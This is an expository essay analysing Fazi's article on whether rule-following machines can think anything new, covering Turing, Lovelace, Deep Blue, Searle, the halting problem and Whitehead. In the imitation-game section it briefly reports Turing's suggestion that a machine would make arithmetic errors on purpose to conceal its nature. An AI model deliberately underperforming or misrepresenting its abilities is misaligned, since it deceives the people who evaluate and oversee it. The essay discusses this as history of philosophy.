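# M. Beatrice Fazi's "Can a Machine Think (Anything New)?": The Argument for Novelty in Rule-Following Machines

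## The question Fazi starts from: Turing's test and Lovelace's objection

People have argued since the 1840s about whether a calculating machine can produce anything that its makers did not put into it. In *Can a machine think (anything new)?* (2018), M. Beatrice Fazi, a philosopher of computation at the University of Sussex, proposes looking for novelty in what machines already do by following rules. In her view, most people overlook this and wait for a machine to depart from its programming and behave more like a person.

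Fazi submitted the article to the journal *AI & Society* in January 2017, almost six years before ChatGPT was released. It appeared online in February 2018 and in print in December 2019, and her later work cites it under the print year. Her cases are a chess computer, automated stock trading and, briefly, machine learning, and the article does not offer a theory of chatbots.

### The imitation game

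Fazi's title adapts a question from the mathematician Alan Turing, "Can machines think?" In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) pointed out that answering it requires definitions of "machine" and "think". If those definitions came from ordinary usage, an opinion poll would settle the question. He thought this absurd, so he replaced the question with a game.

A man, a woman and an interrogator play Turing's imitation game. The interrogator sits in a separate room and tries to work out, from typed messages, which of the other two is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing thought the question worth asking was whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. People now use the name "Turing test" for a simplified version in which the interrogator has to tell a machine from a person. Turing predicted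 that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of being right after five minutes.

The game excludes looks, voice and strength, and allows any subject that people can type about. The machine also has to hide what it is good at. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the player is asked to add 34957 to 70764, waits about half a minute, and answers 105621, which is too low by 100. Later in his paper, Turing explains that a machine programmed for the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, since its accuracy would otherwise reveal that it was a machine.

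Turing recognized that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does." He called this a very strong objection but set it aside, because nobody need worry about it if some machine could play the game well after all. Fazi does not quote the passage, but she wants to examine the possibility he set aside.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's replies

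The word "new" in Fazi's title refers to an older dispute about whether a machine can originate anything. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published a translation of a paper on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. In the long notes she added, *Notes by the Translator*, she warned that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform." She wrote that it can follow a mathematical analysis but cannot anticipate any mathematical truth, and that its purpose is to help us use what we already know.

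Lovelace did not deny that machines could produce anything new, though that remark alone may suggest she did. Elsewhere in the notes she supposes that if the relations between musical pitches were expressed in a form the engine could work on, it "might compose elaborate and scientific pieces of music". She also imagines inventing mathematical laws arbitrarily and setting the engine to work on them. This would yield numbers nobody would otherwise have thought of obtaining, though she considered the exercise hardly more than a "philosophical amusement". So she allowed that the engine could produce results nobody had before, and denied only that it could originate anything. Fazi is concerned instead with "a new kind of thinking", meaning a way of thinking unlike any other. Much of the difficulty in judging her argument is in distinguishing this from a new result.

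Turing replied to Lovelace's remark twice. In his first reply, he replaced it with a related claim, that a machine can never "take us by surprise", and rejected that claim. He said machines surprised him all the time, largely because he worked out their behavior hastily or not at all. A critic might answer that the surprise came from his own mind and was no credit to the machine, but he said the same would be true of a surprise that came from a person or a book. He suspected that the objection rested on a mistake common among mathematicians and philosophers, who assume that a mind presented with a fact sees all its consequences at once. Because that assumption is false, working out the consequences can add to what we know.

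His second reply is that machines can learn. Turing suggested writing a simple program that copies a child's mind rather than an adult's, and then teaching it, partly by rewards and punishments. The teacher would often have little idea of what was going on inside the pupil, so the claim that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do begins to look strange. But a computer runs on fixed rules, and learning seems to change them. Turing's solution was that the basic rules stay fixed while learning changes lesser rules that are only temporarily valid. He offered the Constitution of the United States as a parallel.

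A later criticism of Turing's first reply is that surprising someone is different from originating something. Lovelace's notes never mention surprise. A burst pipe surprises a householder without originating anything, and a mathematician can prove an original theorem that colleagues had expected for years. Turing's surprises came from sums he had skipped, so they are evidence about his calculating more than about the machine. The criticism extends to learning machines, on the ground that learning to do a task well is a lesser kind of independence than being able to question the terms of the task. It does not apply to the point about consequences, which does not depend on anyone being surprised.

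Natale and Henrickson (2022) respond to the same dispute in *The Lovelace Effect*. They recommend focusing more on the situations in which users perceive a machine as original and less on what the machine itself can do, which is Fazi's focus.

Fazi never mentions Lovelace, but her argument works as an answer to Lovelace's objection. She grants that machines do as they are told but denies that this rules out novelty. She focuses on machines that do exactly what they are supposed to do, such as Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, rather than on computers that surprise us or do what they are not supposed to do. She also differs from Turing, who thought intelligent behavior involved a slight departure from the "completely disciplined behaviour" of computation, whereas Fazi looks for novelty within that disciplined behavior.

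Whether this answers Lovelace's objection depends on how one reads it. If she meant that the engine is not the source of the truths it prints, then a distinctive way of reaching those truths does not answer her, because a person still had to supply the instructions on punched cards. Fazi makes a stronger claim in *Machines That Create* (2024), where she writes that a computational process "brings itself into being". Her grounds for this claim come from her book *Contingent Computation* (2018), and the article does not supply them.

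### The simulative paradigm

Fazi uses the term "simulative paradigm" for what keeps people from taking her approach. She means a shared frame of reference in AI, and often a benchmark of success, in which machine thought is valued to the extent that it resembles something else. She is not using "paradigm" as the historian of science Thomas Kuhn did, for the settled practices of a science in a given period.

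In the narrow sense, this something else is human thought. Turing's game is the model for this, although Fazi grants that Turing never explicitly claimed that all human thinking is computation. The founders of AI adopted this aim. Fazi notes that in the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name, they held that every feature of intelligence could be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it".

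The wide sense includes life itself and lived experience, which is what a living being senses, feels and undergoes in a particular time and place. Fazi is thinking of software that adapts, mutates and evolves as organisms do, and of models of computing that add input from the surroundings to the algorithm. The people who build these may have no interest in fooling an interrogator, but on her account they are still trying to make computation more like the living world from which human thought arises.

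Fazi needs the wide sense because an attack on the narrow sense alone would have applied to few working researchers. She acknowledges that passing the Turing test was no longer a main goal of AI research and that no machine had yet passed it, though later results have made the second statement out of date. The wide sense also covers the many philosophers who hold that a machine can at best offer a thin reduction of the thinking that comes from lived experience. They mean this as a criticism of AI, but in Fazi's view they too treat human thought as the original and the machine as the copy.

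If copying a person, evolving like an organism and responding to the environment all count as simulation, it becomes hard to name a research program that doesn't, so the label is less informative about any one of them. The label works best where someone has written imitation into the rules.

### Computational creativity

Fazi takes a different approach to novelty in computing from that of computational creativity, the field whose researchers build programs that paint, compose, write or find theorems. She thinks the field is looking for machines that are less like machines, and that it risks implicitly judging them by how well they imitate people. In its debates, researchers value qualities that people admire in creative people, such as insight, intuition and improvisation, so a machine gets credit for novelty when it does something we would call creative in a human.

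Fazi's example is the Turing Tests in the Creative Arts, a competition sponsored by an institute at Dartmouth College. It had only just begun when she wrote. The 2017 categories were for software that could write sonnets, complete a short story, accompany a human musician or partner a human dancer. To pass, an entry had to convince a majority of the judges that a person had made the work. According to Dartmouth's *Awards Announced for 2017 Turing Tests in Creative Arts* (2017), one entry passed, a musical accompaniment program from Christopher Raphael of Indiana University. The short-story category proved so difficult that nobody entered.

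Daniel Rockmore, one of the organizers, hoped the contest would inspire human invention, and the organizers did not see it as a fight between people and computers. But the rules still support Fazi's argument. The previous year's music test had set software against human DJs, which proved little because so much dance music is already electronic. In Dartmouth's *For Turing Tests, Machines Write Poems, Stories, Even Dance* (2017), the contest's co-creator Michael Casey explains the harder version by telling the computers that "you have to come to our game now," which sums up the simulative paradigm.

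Fazi concedes that it would be unfair to treat the field as concerned only with simulating human creativity, and that modeling creativity in machines can teach us what it is in people. She also notes that researchers dispute Dartmouth-style tests. One of her sources, Colton and Wiggins's 2012 survey *Computational Creativity*, leaves room for systems that behave "in wholly different ways, and to different ends, from people". Colton and Wiggins object that blind comparison with human work encourages pastiche, and they see promise in kinds of creation that people would find difficult or impossible. Pease and Colton, in *On impact and evaluation in Computational Creativity*, complain that these tests leave out the interaction that gave Turing's game much of its power. Colton, Cook and colleagues, in *On Acid Drops and Teardrops*, argue that such tests have worsened the bias against software-made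 work.

Researchers had criticized imitation before Fazi did, partly for the same reasons. Her worry still applies in a weaker form, because Colton and Wiggins define their subject by behavior that "unbiased observers would deem to be creative", and observers learned the word "creative" from human cases. Colton and Wiggins also consider surprise essential. One of their examples is a program that arranged rectangles into a city skyline and scored each arrangement by a formula that a second program had invented. One formula rewarded crowding in the center, and the software stacked buildings on top of one another. Colton and Wiggins value the result because it broke with reality and shows how software can surprise people. One could equally say that the program did just what its formula required, which is the description Fazi would have us start from.

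Fazi has since extended the complaint to generative AI, which produces text, images and sound on request. She argues that people call the outputs creative because they find them strikingly human.

### Algorithms, Turing machines and formal systems

Fazi's argument depends on what it means for a computer to follow a rule. An algorithm, such as the procedure for long division, is a finite list of explicit instructions for completing a task step by step, without any use of judgment. Turing imagined a human clerk who has a book of rules and unlimited paper, and who may not deviate from the rules in any detail. A single instruction can be as simple as "if the number stored in a certain place is zero, go to a specified instruction; otherwise, continue to the next one."

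A Turing machine, which Turing described in a paper published in 1936, is an idealized version of that clerk. It has an endless tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite number of internal states. For each combination of state and symbol, a table fixes what the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. Some of these machines are universal, meaning they can reproduce the behavior of any other Turing machine when given a description of it. This is why a single computer can do the work of many machines by running different programs.

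A formal axiomatic system consists of starting statements, called axioms, and explicit rules for deriving further statements by manipulating symbols. For example, if the axiom is "0 is even" and the rule is "if n is even, then n + 2 is even", applying the rule twice gives "4 is even". Checking this doesn't require knowing what "even" means, because the rule works only on the form of the statements, and a machine could keep producing such statements forever. Fazi considers the algorithm the technique proper to this kind of reasoning, which "needs nothing but itself in order to prove its validity".

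Anyone who has the table, the starting state and the inputs can in principle predict everything such a machine will do, but without the table prediction may be hopeless. Turing had written a small program for the computer at Manchester that answered one sixteen-digit number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict its answer to an untried number. The program followed a rule at every step, and its answers were hard to predict because of what the observer did not know, whereas Fazi is looking for novelty in the computation itself.

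## The article's argument, step by step

Fazi wrote her article as a continuous essay and did not number its steps. In her order, they are roughly these:

1. When computers predict and decide, they calculate.
2. People accept that a person who works out the best means to an end may invent something new, but they deny this of a machine.
3. Attempts to automate thought, from Leibniz to Turing, treat reasoning as work on symbols according to rules, detached from any particular time, place or subject.
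4. People deny novelty to machines mainly because they see a gulf between mechanism and lived experience, and only partly because machines run programs.
5. Critics of mechanized thought and engineers who try to make machines lifelike are both dissatisfied with bare formal rules.
6. We can accept the gulf without ranking one side above the other, and study computation on its own terms.
7. Machine-learning systems that their own makers cannot read already escape judgment by human standards.

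From this she concludes that we should ask whether a machine can produce something new by following its rules, instead of by breaking them.

### Deep Blue, stock trading and Odysseus

A chess computer like Deep Blue looks ahead by trying its possible moves, the opponent's possible replies, its own answers to those, and so on to a certain depth. It scores the positions it reaches and picks the move that leads to the best score it can secure against good replies. Fazi puts Deep Blue's speed at 200 million positions a second and thinks it beat Kasparov because it predicted better, by calculating faster and on a larger scale. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, who built the machine, report in *Deep Blue* (2001) that it averaged 126 million positions a second in the longer searches of the match, with a sustained peak of 330 million.

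Her other example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell securities according to a strategy that people wrote beforehand. The programs scan several markets and place orders in fractions of a second.

Both are examples of instrumental rationality, which is reasoning that picks efficient means to a given end. Fazi asks whether such reasoning can ever produce a new thought, and points out that we readily accept that it can in people. Odysseus had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens sing without steering toward them. Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno, of the Frankfurt School of social theory, made his cunning the model of instrumental reason, which they meant as a criticism. Fazi argues that we can still call his trick inventive.

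In Homer, though, Odysseus gets the plan from the goddess Circe, who warns him about the Sirens and tells him to have his men tie him up. If the plan was new, Circe deserves the credit, much as Lovelace would have credited whoever wrote the engine's instructions. So the story supports the claim that a means to an end can be inventive, but not the harder claim that there can be novelty in carrying out the instructions.

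### Leibniz and Turing on mechanical reasoning

Fazi traces the idea of automated thought to Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, the seventeenth-century philosopher and mathematician. Leibniz wanted a universal science of reasoning. It would start from a compendium of all human knowledge, express that knowledge in suitable symbols, and reduce the rules of deduction to operations on the symbols. People who disagreed could then say "let us calculate" and settle the matter by calculation. He never worked out the project in detail.

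The mathematician David Hilbert had asked whether some definite method could decide, for any proposition, whether it is provable. Turing's 1936 paper showed that no method could. To show this, Turing had to define exactly what a method is, which he did with his idealized clerk, the Turing machine. According to Fazi, Leibniz proposed a machine of thought, whereas Turing treated thought as if it already behaved like a machine.

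Both men have confidence in abstraction. A procedure that does not depend on content can be applied to any content, so both could hope for a universal method.

Leibniz believed the world had a matching order, since he held that everything has a sufficient reason for being as it is. Fazi takes this as a sign that projects to automate thought also involve claims about what exists. Her later examples include cognitive scientists who explain intelligent behavior by computations in the brain, and the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who holds that "all is algorithm".

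Leibniz is a more complicated predecessor than this suggests, because he hoped to reduce reasoning to calculation but also denied that mechanism could account for a mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes a passage in which he imagines a machine that seems to think and perceive, enlarged until a visitor can walk around inside it as in a mill. The visitor would find parts pushing one another but nothing that explains a perception. Fazi does not discuss this objection to mechanism.

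### Why people deny that machines produce anything new

Fazi thinks the fact that someone programs machines cannot fully explain why people deny them novelty, because programs that learn to change their behavior without explicit instructions have existed for some time. In her view, the deeper reason is that computing means abstracting, which leaves out lived experience.

Fazi finds two complaints in twentieth-century philosophy. Horkheimer and other critics of instrumental reason considered thought detached from the particular dangerous, and Horkheimer warned that it ends in "the automatizing of society and human behaviour". Existentialists, phenomenologists (who start from lived experience) and poststructuralists considered mechanical thought inferior because a fixed procedure cannot contain the variety of living thought. The second complaint also appears outside philosophy. *How Hard Is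 Chess?*, an essay on Deep Blue in Time, argues that the computer has no mind because it wants nothing, fears nothing and doesn't care about chess.

This may well be why many people are skeptical, though Fazi supports it with readings of philosophers, not with evidence about what most people believe. Explaining why people hold a belief also does not show that it is false. People who think a programmed machine cannot originate anything still have an argument for that view, whatever else leads them to believe it.

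Fazi then connects the critics with their apparent opponents, the engineers who try to make software more lifelike. Although the critics want to protect thinking from formal rules and the engineers want to enrich those rules, both assume that formal computation is impoverished on its own, an assumption Fazi wants to overturn.

The computer scientist Korf (1997), in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, noted that IBM's website denied that its chess computer used artificial intelligence, apparently because IBM equated AI with simulating human intelligence. Korf thought this was a mistake, since AI includes many techniques that are not psychologically plausible, and the kind of search Deep Blue used is among the oldest of them. His reply supports Fazi's complaint about the public image of AI, but it also suggests that people in the field had less need to hear it.

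### Accepting the gulf

Fazi accepts that machines and life are as different as the critics say, but she doesn't treat the difference as a defect. She proposes that computation has a different "order of intelligibility", or its own way of making things understandable. A computational procedure would then be a distinct kind of entity, alongside living organisms, physical objects and mathematical ideas. She calls this "onto-epistemological autonomy", meaning that computation has its own ways of existing and of producing knowledge, neither of which derives from ours. She denies that this is Platonism, because she means actual running processes, not ideal ones. She also denies that it revives mind-body dualism.

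Fazi gives little support for this step. She writes that we cannot dismiss the machine's way of working as reductive, because moving away from the simulative paradigm invalidates the assumption that machines only represent humans. Deciding to stop measuring machines against people lets her see whether she finds anything interesting without the comparison, but it does not show that the comparison was wrong.

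People call machine learning systems black boxes because companies keep them secret and because they are so complex that even their programmers cannot fully follow them. Fazi is interested in the complexity. She argues that if we cannot tell what is going on inside a system, we cannot judge its learning by how well it simulates ours, and so machine learning "is making a crack in the simulative paradigm".

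This is the weakest step in the article. Turing's interrogator sees only typed answers, so the imitation game works equally well on a machine that nobody understands. Opacity is also not unique to machine learning. The Washington Examiner's *Be Afraid* (1997) quotes Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's builders, saying of its choice of move that "you can never know for sure exactly why it did what it did." In her 2024 article, Fazi describes machine learning as set up to imitate how humans learn from experience, and neural networks as an attempt to mimic brain processes. Both therefore fall within the simulative paradigm as she broadly defines it.

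### How different was Deep Blue?

Fazi claims that Deep Blue won because it thought in a completely different way from Kasparov, and from all of us. The difference in their speeds supports her claim, as *Be Afraid* puts Kasparov at three positions a second at most. *Post-human mathematics* (2013) argues more generally from such differences in capacity. People can hold only about seven digits in short-term memory, far fewer than a computer can, and the paper concludes that if computers think, their thinking must be very different in nature from ours.

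But the scores that guided the search came largely from people. Campbell and colleagues explain that the chess chips recognized about 8,000 patterns, such as those concerning the king's safety, and that the team created and weighted most of them by hand. They considered the 1996 machine's searching ability acceptable and spent most of the time before the rematch on this scoring system. A database of 700,000 grandmaster games also biased the computer toward openings that strong players favored, and in some positions it could play a move from the database without searching.

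The computer scientist Drew McDermott thought the difference between Deep Blue and human players was easy to overstate. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), he pointed out that chess masters could read a log of the machine's calculations, which was why IBM would not show the logs to Kasparov during the match. He also asked how anyone knows what grandmasters do, since they are unaware of most of what goes on in their own heads. If much of their skill consists of comparing a position with 10,000 others they have studied, a computer doing the same would look just as blind as Deep Blue. McDermott agreed, though, that grandmasters probably don't search the way Deep Blue did.

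Turing once wrote a chess program for a person to carry out on paper, and that person did not need to know how to play chess. In principle, a very patient clerk could work through Deep Blue's program too, but at one position a second, the clerk would need about 700 years to cover what the machine covered in three minutes. A gap that large may deserve to count as a difference in kind, and Fazi says that automated trading works on a different scale. But it is not obvious that speeding up a procedure turns it into a new form of thought, and she gives no argument that it does.

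### A new kind of thinking and a new result

If Deep Blue did have its own way of thinking, that would give Fazi the novelty she says is at stake, a new kind of thinking. It would not follow that the machine produced new results. A computer that searches its way to the move a grandmaster would have played by instinct has only found a new method of reaching an old result. New results can also come from an old method, as when a student multiplies two numbers that nobody has multiplied before.

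Two of Deep Blue's games, both described in *Be Afraid*, show that the same general method can produce both play that no person would try and play that people recognize as their own. In the first game of the 1996 match, which Kasparov went on to win, the computer spent two moves capturing a stray pawn while its own king was under attack. No human player would have dared, but the computer had calculated that its pieces could get back in time, and it won the game. In the second game of the 1997 match, Kasparov steered toward a blocked position that offered little to calculate. The computer won again, and this time grandmasters said they would have taken it for one of the great human players. Its scoring system gave rooks partial credit for a file blocked by a pawn that might capture its way out, a feature that was critical in that game, according to Campbell and colleagues.

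People can also adopt new results without adopting the method that produced them. Simon and Seirawan (1997), in *The Implications of Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, expected chess players to embrace new knowledge from computers and improve faster as a result. A player who learns from a computer that a position is good can use that fact without searching millions of positions.

Another problem is that a machine can differ from people without doing anything new. According to Korf, the core ideas behind Deep Blue's search date from the 1950s or earlier. If searching in this way was a new kind of thinking, it was new when someone first ran such a program, and by 1997 it was about forty years old. Fazi needs to explain in what sense an ordinary run of an ordinary program can produce something new. She claims elsewhere that it can, based on the metaphysics in *Contingent Computation*, but in the article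 she argues only that machines differ from people.

### Searle's Chinese room

To claim that Deep Blue thought differently from Kasparov is to assume that it thought. The best-known argument against that assumption comes from the philosopher John Searle. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and an English rule book. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. By following the rules, he passes back symbols that, unknown to him, are correct answers, and the people outside conclude that someone in the room understands Chinese. He doesn't, and a computer running the same program wouldn't either, because it has nothing that he lacks. Searle argues that programs manipulate symbols only by their form, while minds attach meaning to them, and that manipulating form can never supply meaning.

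According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, perhaps the most common reply is that the man is only part of a system, and the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rule book, follow it in his head and leave the room, and he still would not know the Chinese word for hamburger. Others reply that running the program might create a second mind, separate from the man's, so his failure to understand Chinese does not show that the second mind fails to understand it.

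Fazi doesn't need either reply, because both defend the idea that a machine could understand Chinese as a Chinese speaker does. She mentions Searle only briefly, as holding that computers merely simulate human cognition, which places him within the simulative paradigm. She could grant that Deep Blue attached no meaning to its symbols and say that working on form alone is the kind of thinking she means.

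But Searle's conclusion is broader than that, because he does not limit it to human thinking. He accepts that machines can think, since he regards brains as machines, but he writes in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) that "no program by itself is sufficient for thinking". To answer him, Fazi would have to explain why following rules counts as thought at all. She describes machine thought as procedural, instrumental and operational, but a washing machine's cycle also fits that description.

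McDermott offers one possible reason by comparing Deep Blue to an airplane. An airplane's wings don't flap as a bird's do, but we still call what it does flying, and he thinks it would be just as odd to deny that the computer thinks about chess. On this view, the achievement matters, not the means. This is a good reply to Searle but an awkward one for Fazi, because we would then call Deep Blue a thinker for doing well at something we already count as thinking when people do it.

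In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal section on algorithmic thought, Fazi (2021) states her assumptions more openly. She writes that studying algorithmic thought means accepting that algorithms can be agents or expressions of thought. She treats "thought" as broader than "reason", which draws logical inferences. Since nobody agrees on what thinking is, she holds that we are free to conceive of it in different ways, some suited to living beings and others to machines. This is a reasonable starting point for an inquiry, but it gives Searle no reason to change his mind.

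A related objection challenges the idea that computation has its own way of existing. A computer physically contains voltages, which people interpret as ones and zeros. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) develops the point with a simple machine of Turing's that cycles through three positions. Which position stands for which computational state is arbitrary. Over any given period, we could label the states of a large enough digital counter to match those of any machine that takes no input. If so, computation looks more like a description that people apply than an entity in its own right.

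The objection is weaker against a machine that responds to its surroundings. Deep Blue would have played differently if Kasparov had moved differently, and a counter that matched one run of the program would lack that flexibility. Several of Searle's critics similarly say that a running computer, unlike a program lying on a shelf, is a complicated physical system of causes. Fazi's insistence on actual processes puts her on their side, though she does not discuss the objection.

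### A question instead of a proof

Fazi ends the article by asking whether novelty in computing might rest on the autonomy she has described. Her argument would fail as a proof that machines think new thoughts, because she assumes that they think and never shows how following a rule produces anything new.

Fazi's argument works better as an answer to the many critics who infer, from the fact that computation leaves out lived experience, that nothing new can come of it. She can accept that fact and still reject their conclusion. A machine's lack of lived experience is a reason to doubt that it will produce what lived experience produces, but it doesn't settle what else the machine might produce. Even someone who agrees with Searle about thinking could accept this. To go further, Fazi has to explain how a procedure fixed in advance could bring about anything that was not already there. In her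 last paragraph, she writes that this will involve "reconsidering what rules themselves are."

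## How following rules could produce something new: Gödel, Turing and Whitehead

Fazi began to reconsider rules in an earlier essay, *Incomputable Aesthetics* (2016), and gives the full account in *Contingent Computation* (2018). There she takes the limits of formal reasoning from Turing and the logician Kurt Gödel, and a theory of how new things come to exist from the mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead. She draws on Whitehead in these works but never mentions him in the article.

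In the book, she argues against a view common among theorists of digital media, many of them influenced by the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze. They hold that novelty arises in sensation, which varies continuously, while a digital machine moves in separate steps and returns only what someone put in. Díaz Alva (2023), in *Technics and Contingency*, cites Brian Massumi's phrase for this, "machinic habit". The view is close to Lovelace's objection, in different terms. People who defend computers against this objection usually connect them to something livelier, such as a body or an environment. Fazi (2019), in *Digital aesthetics*, instead looks for indeterminacy in the separate steps themselves.

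### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that counts up from 1 and stops at 10 will finish, but one that counts up from 1 and stops only when it reaches a negative number will run forever. Turing's 1936 work on mechanical reasoning implies that no single program can sort all programs into these two groups.

Suppose there were such a program, H. Given the text of any program and any input, H answers "halts" or "runs forever" after a finite time, and it is always right. We could then use H to build another program, D, which works as follows:

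1. D takes the text of some program P as its input.
2. D uses H to find out whether P halts when P receives its own text as input.
3. If H answers "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H answers "runs forever", D stops.

When D runs on its own text, it loops forever if H's output is "halts" and stops if H's output is "runs forever". H is wrong in both cases, which contradicts our assumption that it is always right. D adds only a loop and a choice between two outcomes to H, so the contradiction must come from assuming that H exists, and no such program can exist.

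This rules out a single method that works for every case, but people can still settle particular cases, as with the two counting programs. A given program on a given input will still either halt or not, even if nobody can work out which.

### Incompleteness

Gödel proved in 1931 that if a formal axiomatic system is consistent, contains enough arithmetic, and has axioms that a machine could list, then there is some statement it can neither prove nor refute. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

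One can add that statement as a new axiom, which gives it a one-line proof. The addition causes no contradiction, because the old system could not refute the statement. (Adding its negation instead would have given a different consistent system.) But the larger system still meets Gödel's conditions, so there is another statement it can neither prove nor refute. Having a machine add axioms forever doesn't avoid this, because the machine's rule for choosing axioms and the axioms it produces form one larger system, to which the theorem applies again.

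The two results are closely connected. If a system proved only truths and settled whether each program halts, a machine could go through the system's proofs one by one until it found the answer for any given program. That machine would be H, which cannot exist, so no such system can exist either.

Fazi uses both results against what she calls metacomputation, the belief that "rational calculation can explain and encompass every element of actuality". She counts Leibniz's universal science among its precursors. The results support her here, since no single formal system of this kind can settle every question even in arithmetic. She concludes that mathematical reasoning goes beyond any finite set of rules we write down for it, not that reason has failed. She prefers Turing's version to Gödel's because Turing found the limit in mechanical procedure itself, whereas Gödel thought human intuition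 could reach truths that a formal system missed, which puts a person back at the center.

Her next step is less secure. In a passage that Díaz Alva quotes, she explains incompleteness as meaning that we can always add more axioms, and incomputability as meaning that "more digits and steps can be added to computation." But having endless digits does not make a number incomputable. Pi has endless digits, yet it is computable in Turing's sense because a short program can produce as many of them as anyone wants. A number is incomputable when no finite rule generates its digits. One example is the number whose nth digit is 1 if the nth program in a list of all programs halts, and 0 if it does not. Each digit has a definite value, but a program that printed them all would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

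The idea that endless digits are related to contingency is much older than Turing. In *Warren Sack reviews The Digital and Its Discontents*, Sack (2025) recalls that Leibniz compared contingent truths to irrational numbers, which no finite calculation can resolve exactly. Fazi seems closer to Leibniz's comparison than to Turing's theorem when she writes of quantities that nobody can fully count.

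### Whitehead's actual occasions

In *Process and Reality* (1929), Whitehead describes a world made of events. Its basic unit is the actual occasion, an event that makes itself determinate and then ends. Things that seem to last, such as stones and people, are long successions of these events grouped together.

An occasion forms by taking things in, which Whitehead calls prehension. In a physical prehension, it takes in occasions that have already finished. In a conceptual prehension, it takes in an eternal object, such as a color or a shape, which is a possibility that can occur in many events without itself happening at any particular time. A moment in which someone sees a red lamp is a rough example, though Whitehead's occasions are much smaller. That moment physically prehends the lamp, the light and the state of the person's eyes a moment earlier, and it conceptually prehends the particular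 shade of red. The same shade can occur in any number of other things.

An occasion begins with something about it still open. It ends when everything about it is settled, and then becomes material for later occasions. Whitehead describes this in terms of feeling and experience, even for events in a stone. Fazi adopts the word "experience" but gives it a minimal meaning, the process by which something determines itself. When she writes that computation has its own experience, she is not claiming that computers are conscious.

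### Computation as an actual occasion

Fazi proposes that a computational process is an actual occasion. It has a physical side, because it manipulates data left by earlier computations, and a conceptual side, in which the incomputable serves as the eternal object. According to Díaz Alva, Fazi thinks the incomputable and the eternal object have the same function because each is an unknown that nobody can grasp apart from the events it enters, and a potential that those events never exhaust. A computation takes a finite series of steps from an infinity it cannot complete, and she holds that it therefore encounters indeterminacy "in each and every iterative process".

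Fazi calls this indeterminacy contingency. A program can have it without breaking its rules because, she argues, the rule is already contingent, "thanks to the infinity that is inscribed in its being preprogrammed." If she is right, this is the mechanism missing from the article, and Lovelace's engine could produce something new while following its instructions exactly.

The comparison with eternal objects has a weak point. Red makes the moment of seeing the lamp a seeing of red rather than green, but it is hard to say what an incomputable number contributes to any particular run of a program, since no program can ever print it in full.

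### A test: Euclid's algorithm

Euclid's algorithm finds the largest number that divides two others exactly. Divide the larger by the smaller, then divide the smaller by the remainder, and continue until nothing is left over. For 48 and 18, the steps are:

48 = 2 × 18 + 12

18 = 1 × 12 + 6

12 = 2 × 6 + 0

The last remainder before zero is 6, which is the answer every time. We also know that the procedure always halts on positive whole numbers, because each remainder is smaller than the one before and none can be negative. So the halting problem poses no difficulty for this program.

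Fazi's argument requires indeterminacy in every computation, but Turing's result only limits what a single method can determine across all programs. It does not show that each program is indeterminate, and the behaviour of a particular program may still be easy to determine.

Fazi and the theorist Luciana Parisi had tried to place the incomputable inside the individual procedure in a 2014 essay, *Do Algorithms Have Fun?*. They used Gregory Chaitin's number Omega, which is the probability that a program will halt if each of its bits is chosen by a coin toss. No program can compute all of Omega's digits, and they are as patternless as the coin tosses. In a passage that Díaz Alva quotes, Parisi and Fazi take this to show that "randomness works within algorithmic procedures". But Omega is a sum over every program that halts. A program that runs Euclid's algorithm on 48 and 18 adds a fixed amount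 to that sum, and its three divisions involve no randomness.

In *Machines That Create*, Fazi writes that contingency in her sense is not randomness, unpredictability, unknowability or chance, and does not come from errors or glitches. A process can therefore be perfectly predictable, as when the answer is always 6, and still be contingent. She wants us to see computation as something that becomes determinate by happening, rather than as a "reductive matrix of total determinism". On this account, the computation exists only when it runs, even if the rule and the two numbers are already given.

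The reply answers the objection about prediction but creates a serious problem for her argument. The halting problem is most naturally understood as a limit on what any procedure can determine, and Fazi has just said that she doesn't mean unknowability. She needs something to be open in the computation itself, whatever anyone knows about it. With 48 and 18, once the rule and the numbers are given, the only thing left open is whether the run takes place. That depends on someone starting the program and on the power staying on, and she wants her argument to work without such outside circumstances.

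### Contingency inside and outside computation

Díaz Alva sorts this debate by asking where contingency comes from. On what he calls the externality thesis, it comes from the computer's surroundings, such as the people and society that use it. On the internality thesis, it belongs to computational technology itself. He is interested in contingency as the production of something new, so he doesn't rely on glitches to support the internality thesis, because calling something a glitch usually means only that nobody expected it. Fazi accepts his distinction and defends internal contingency. She classes the contingency of machine learning as external because machine learning works by induction from data about the world.

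Díaz Alva thinks that Mark Hansen, a media theorist at Duke University, also supports the internality thesis, but in a very different way. Whitehead distinguished pure potentiality, which eternal objects supply, from real potentiality, which finished events make available to the next ones. Fazi builds on pure potentiality, while Hansen builds on real potentiality in *Feed-Forward* (2015). He argues that finished events bring new ones into being rather than remaining inert, which is why sensors and databases matter to him. A device that registers a change in someone's pulse before the person notices it has added something to the world that later events, including that person's own decisions, can draw on.

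When Fazi reviewed Hansen's *Feed-Forward* in 2016, she complained that he had not engaged with the "calculative nature" of the media he discussed. Díaz Alva partly agrees with her but considers the two accounts complementary. On his reading, Hansen explains how computational media add to the sensible world, and Fazi explains what is contingent in their underlying calculations.

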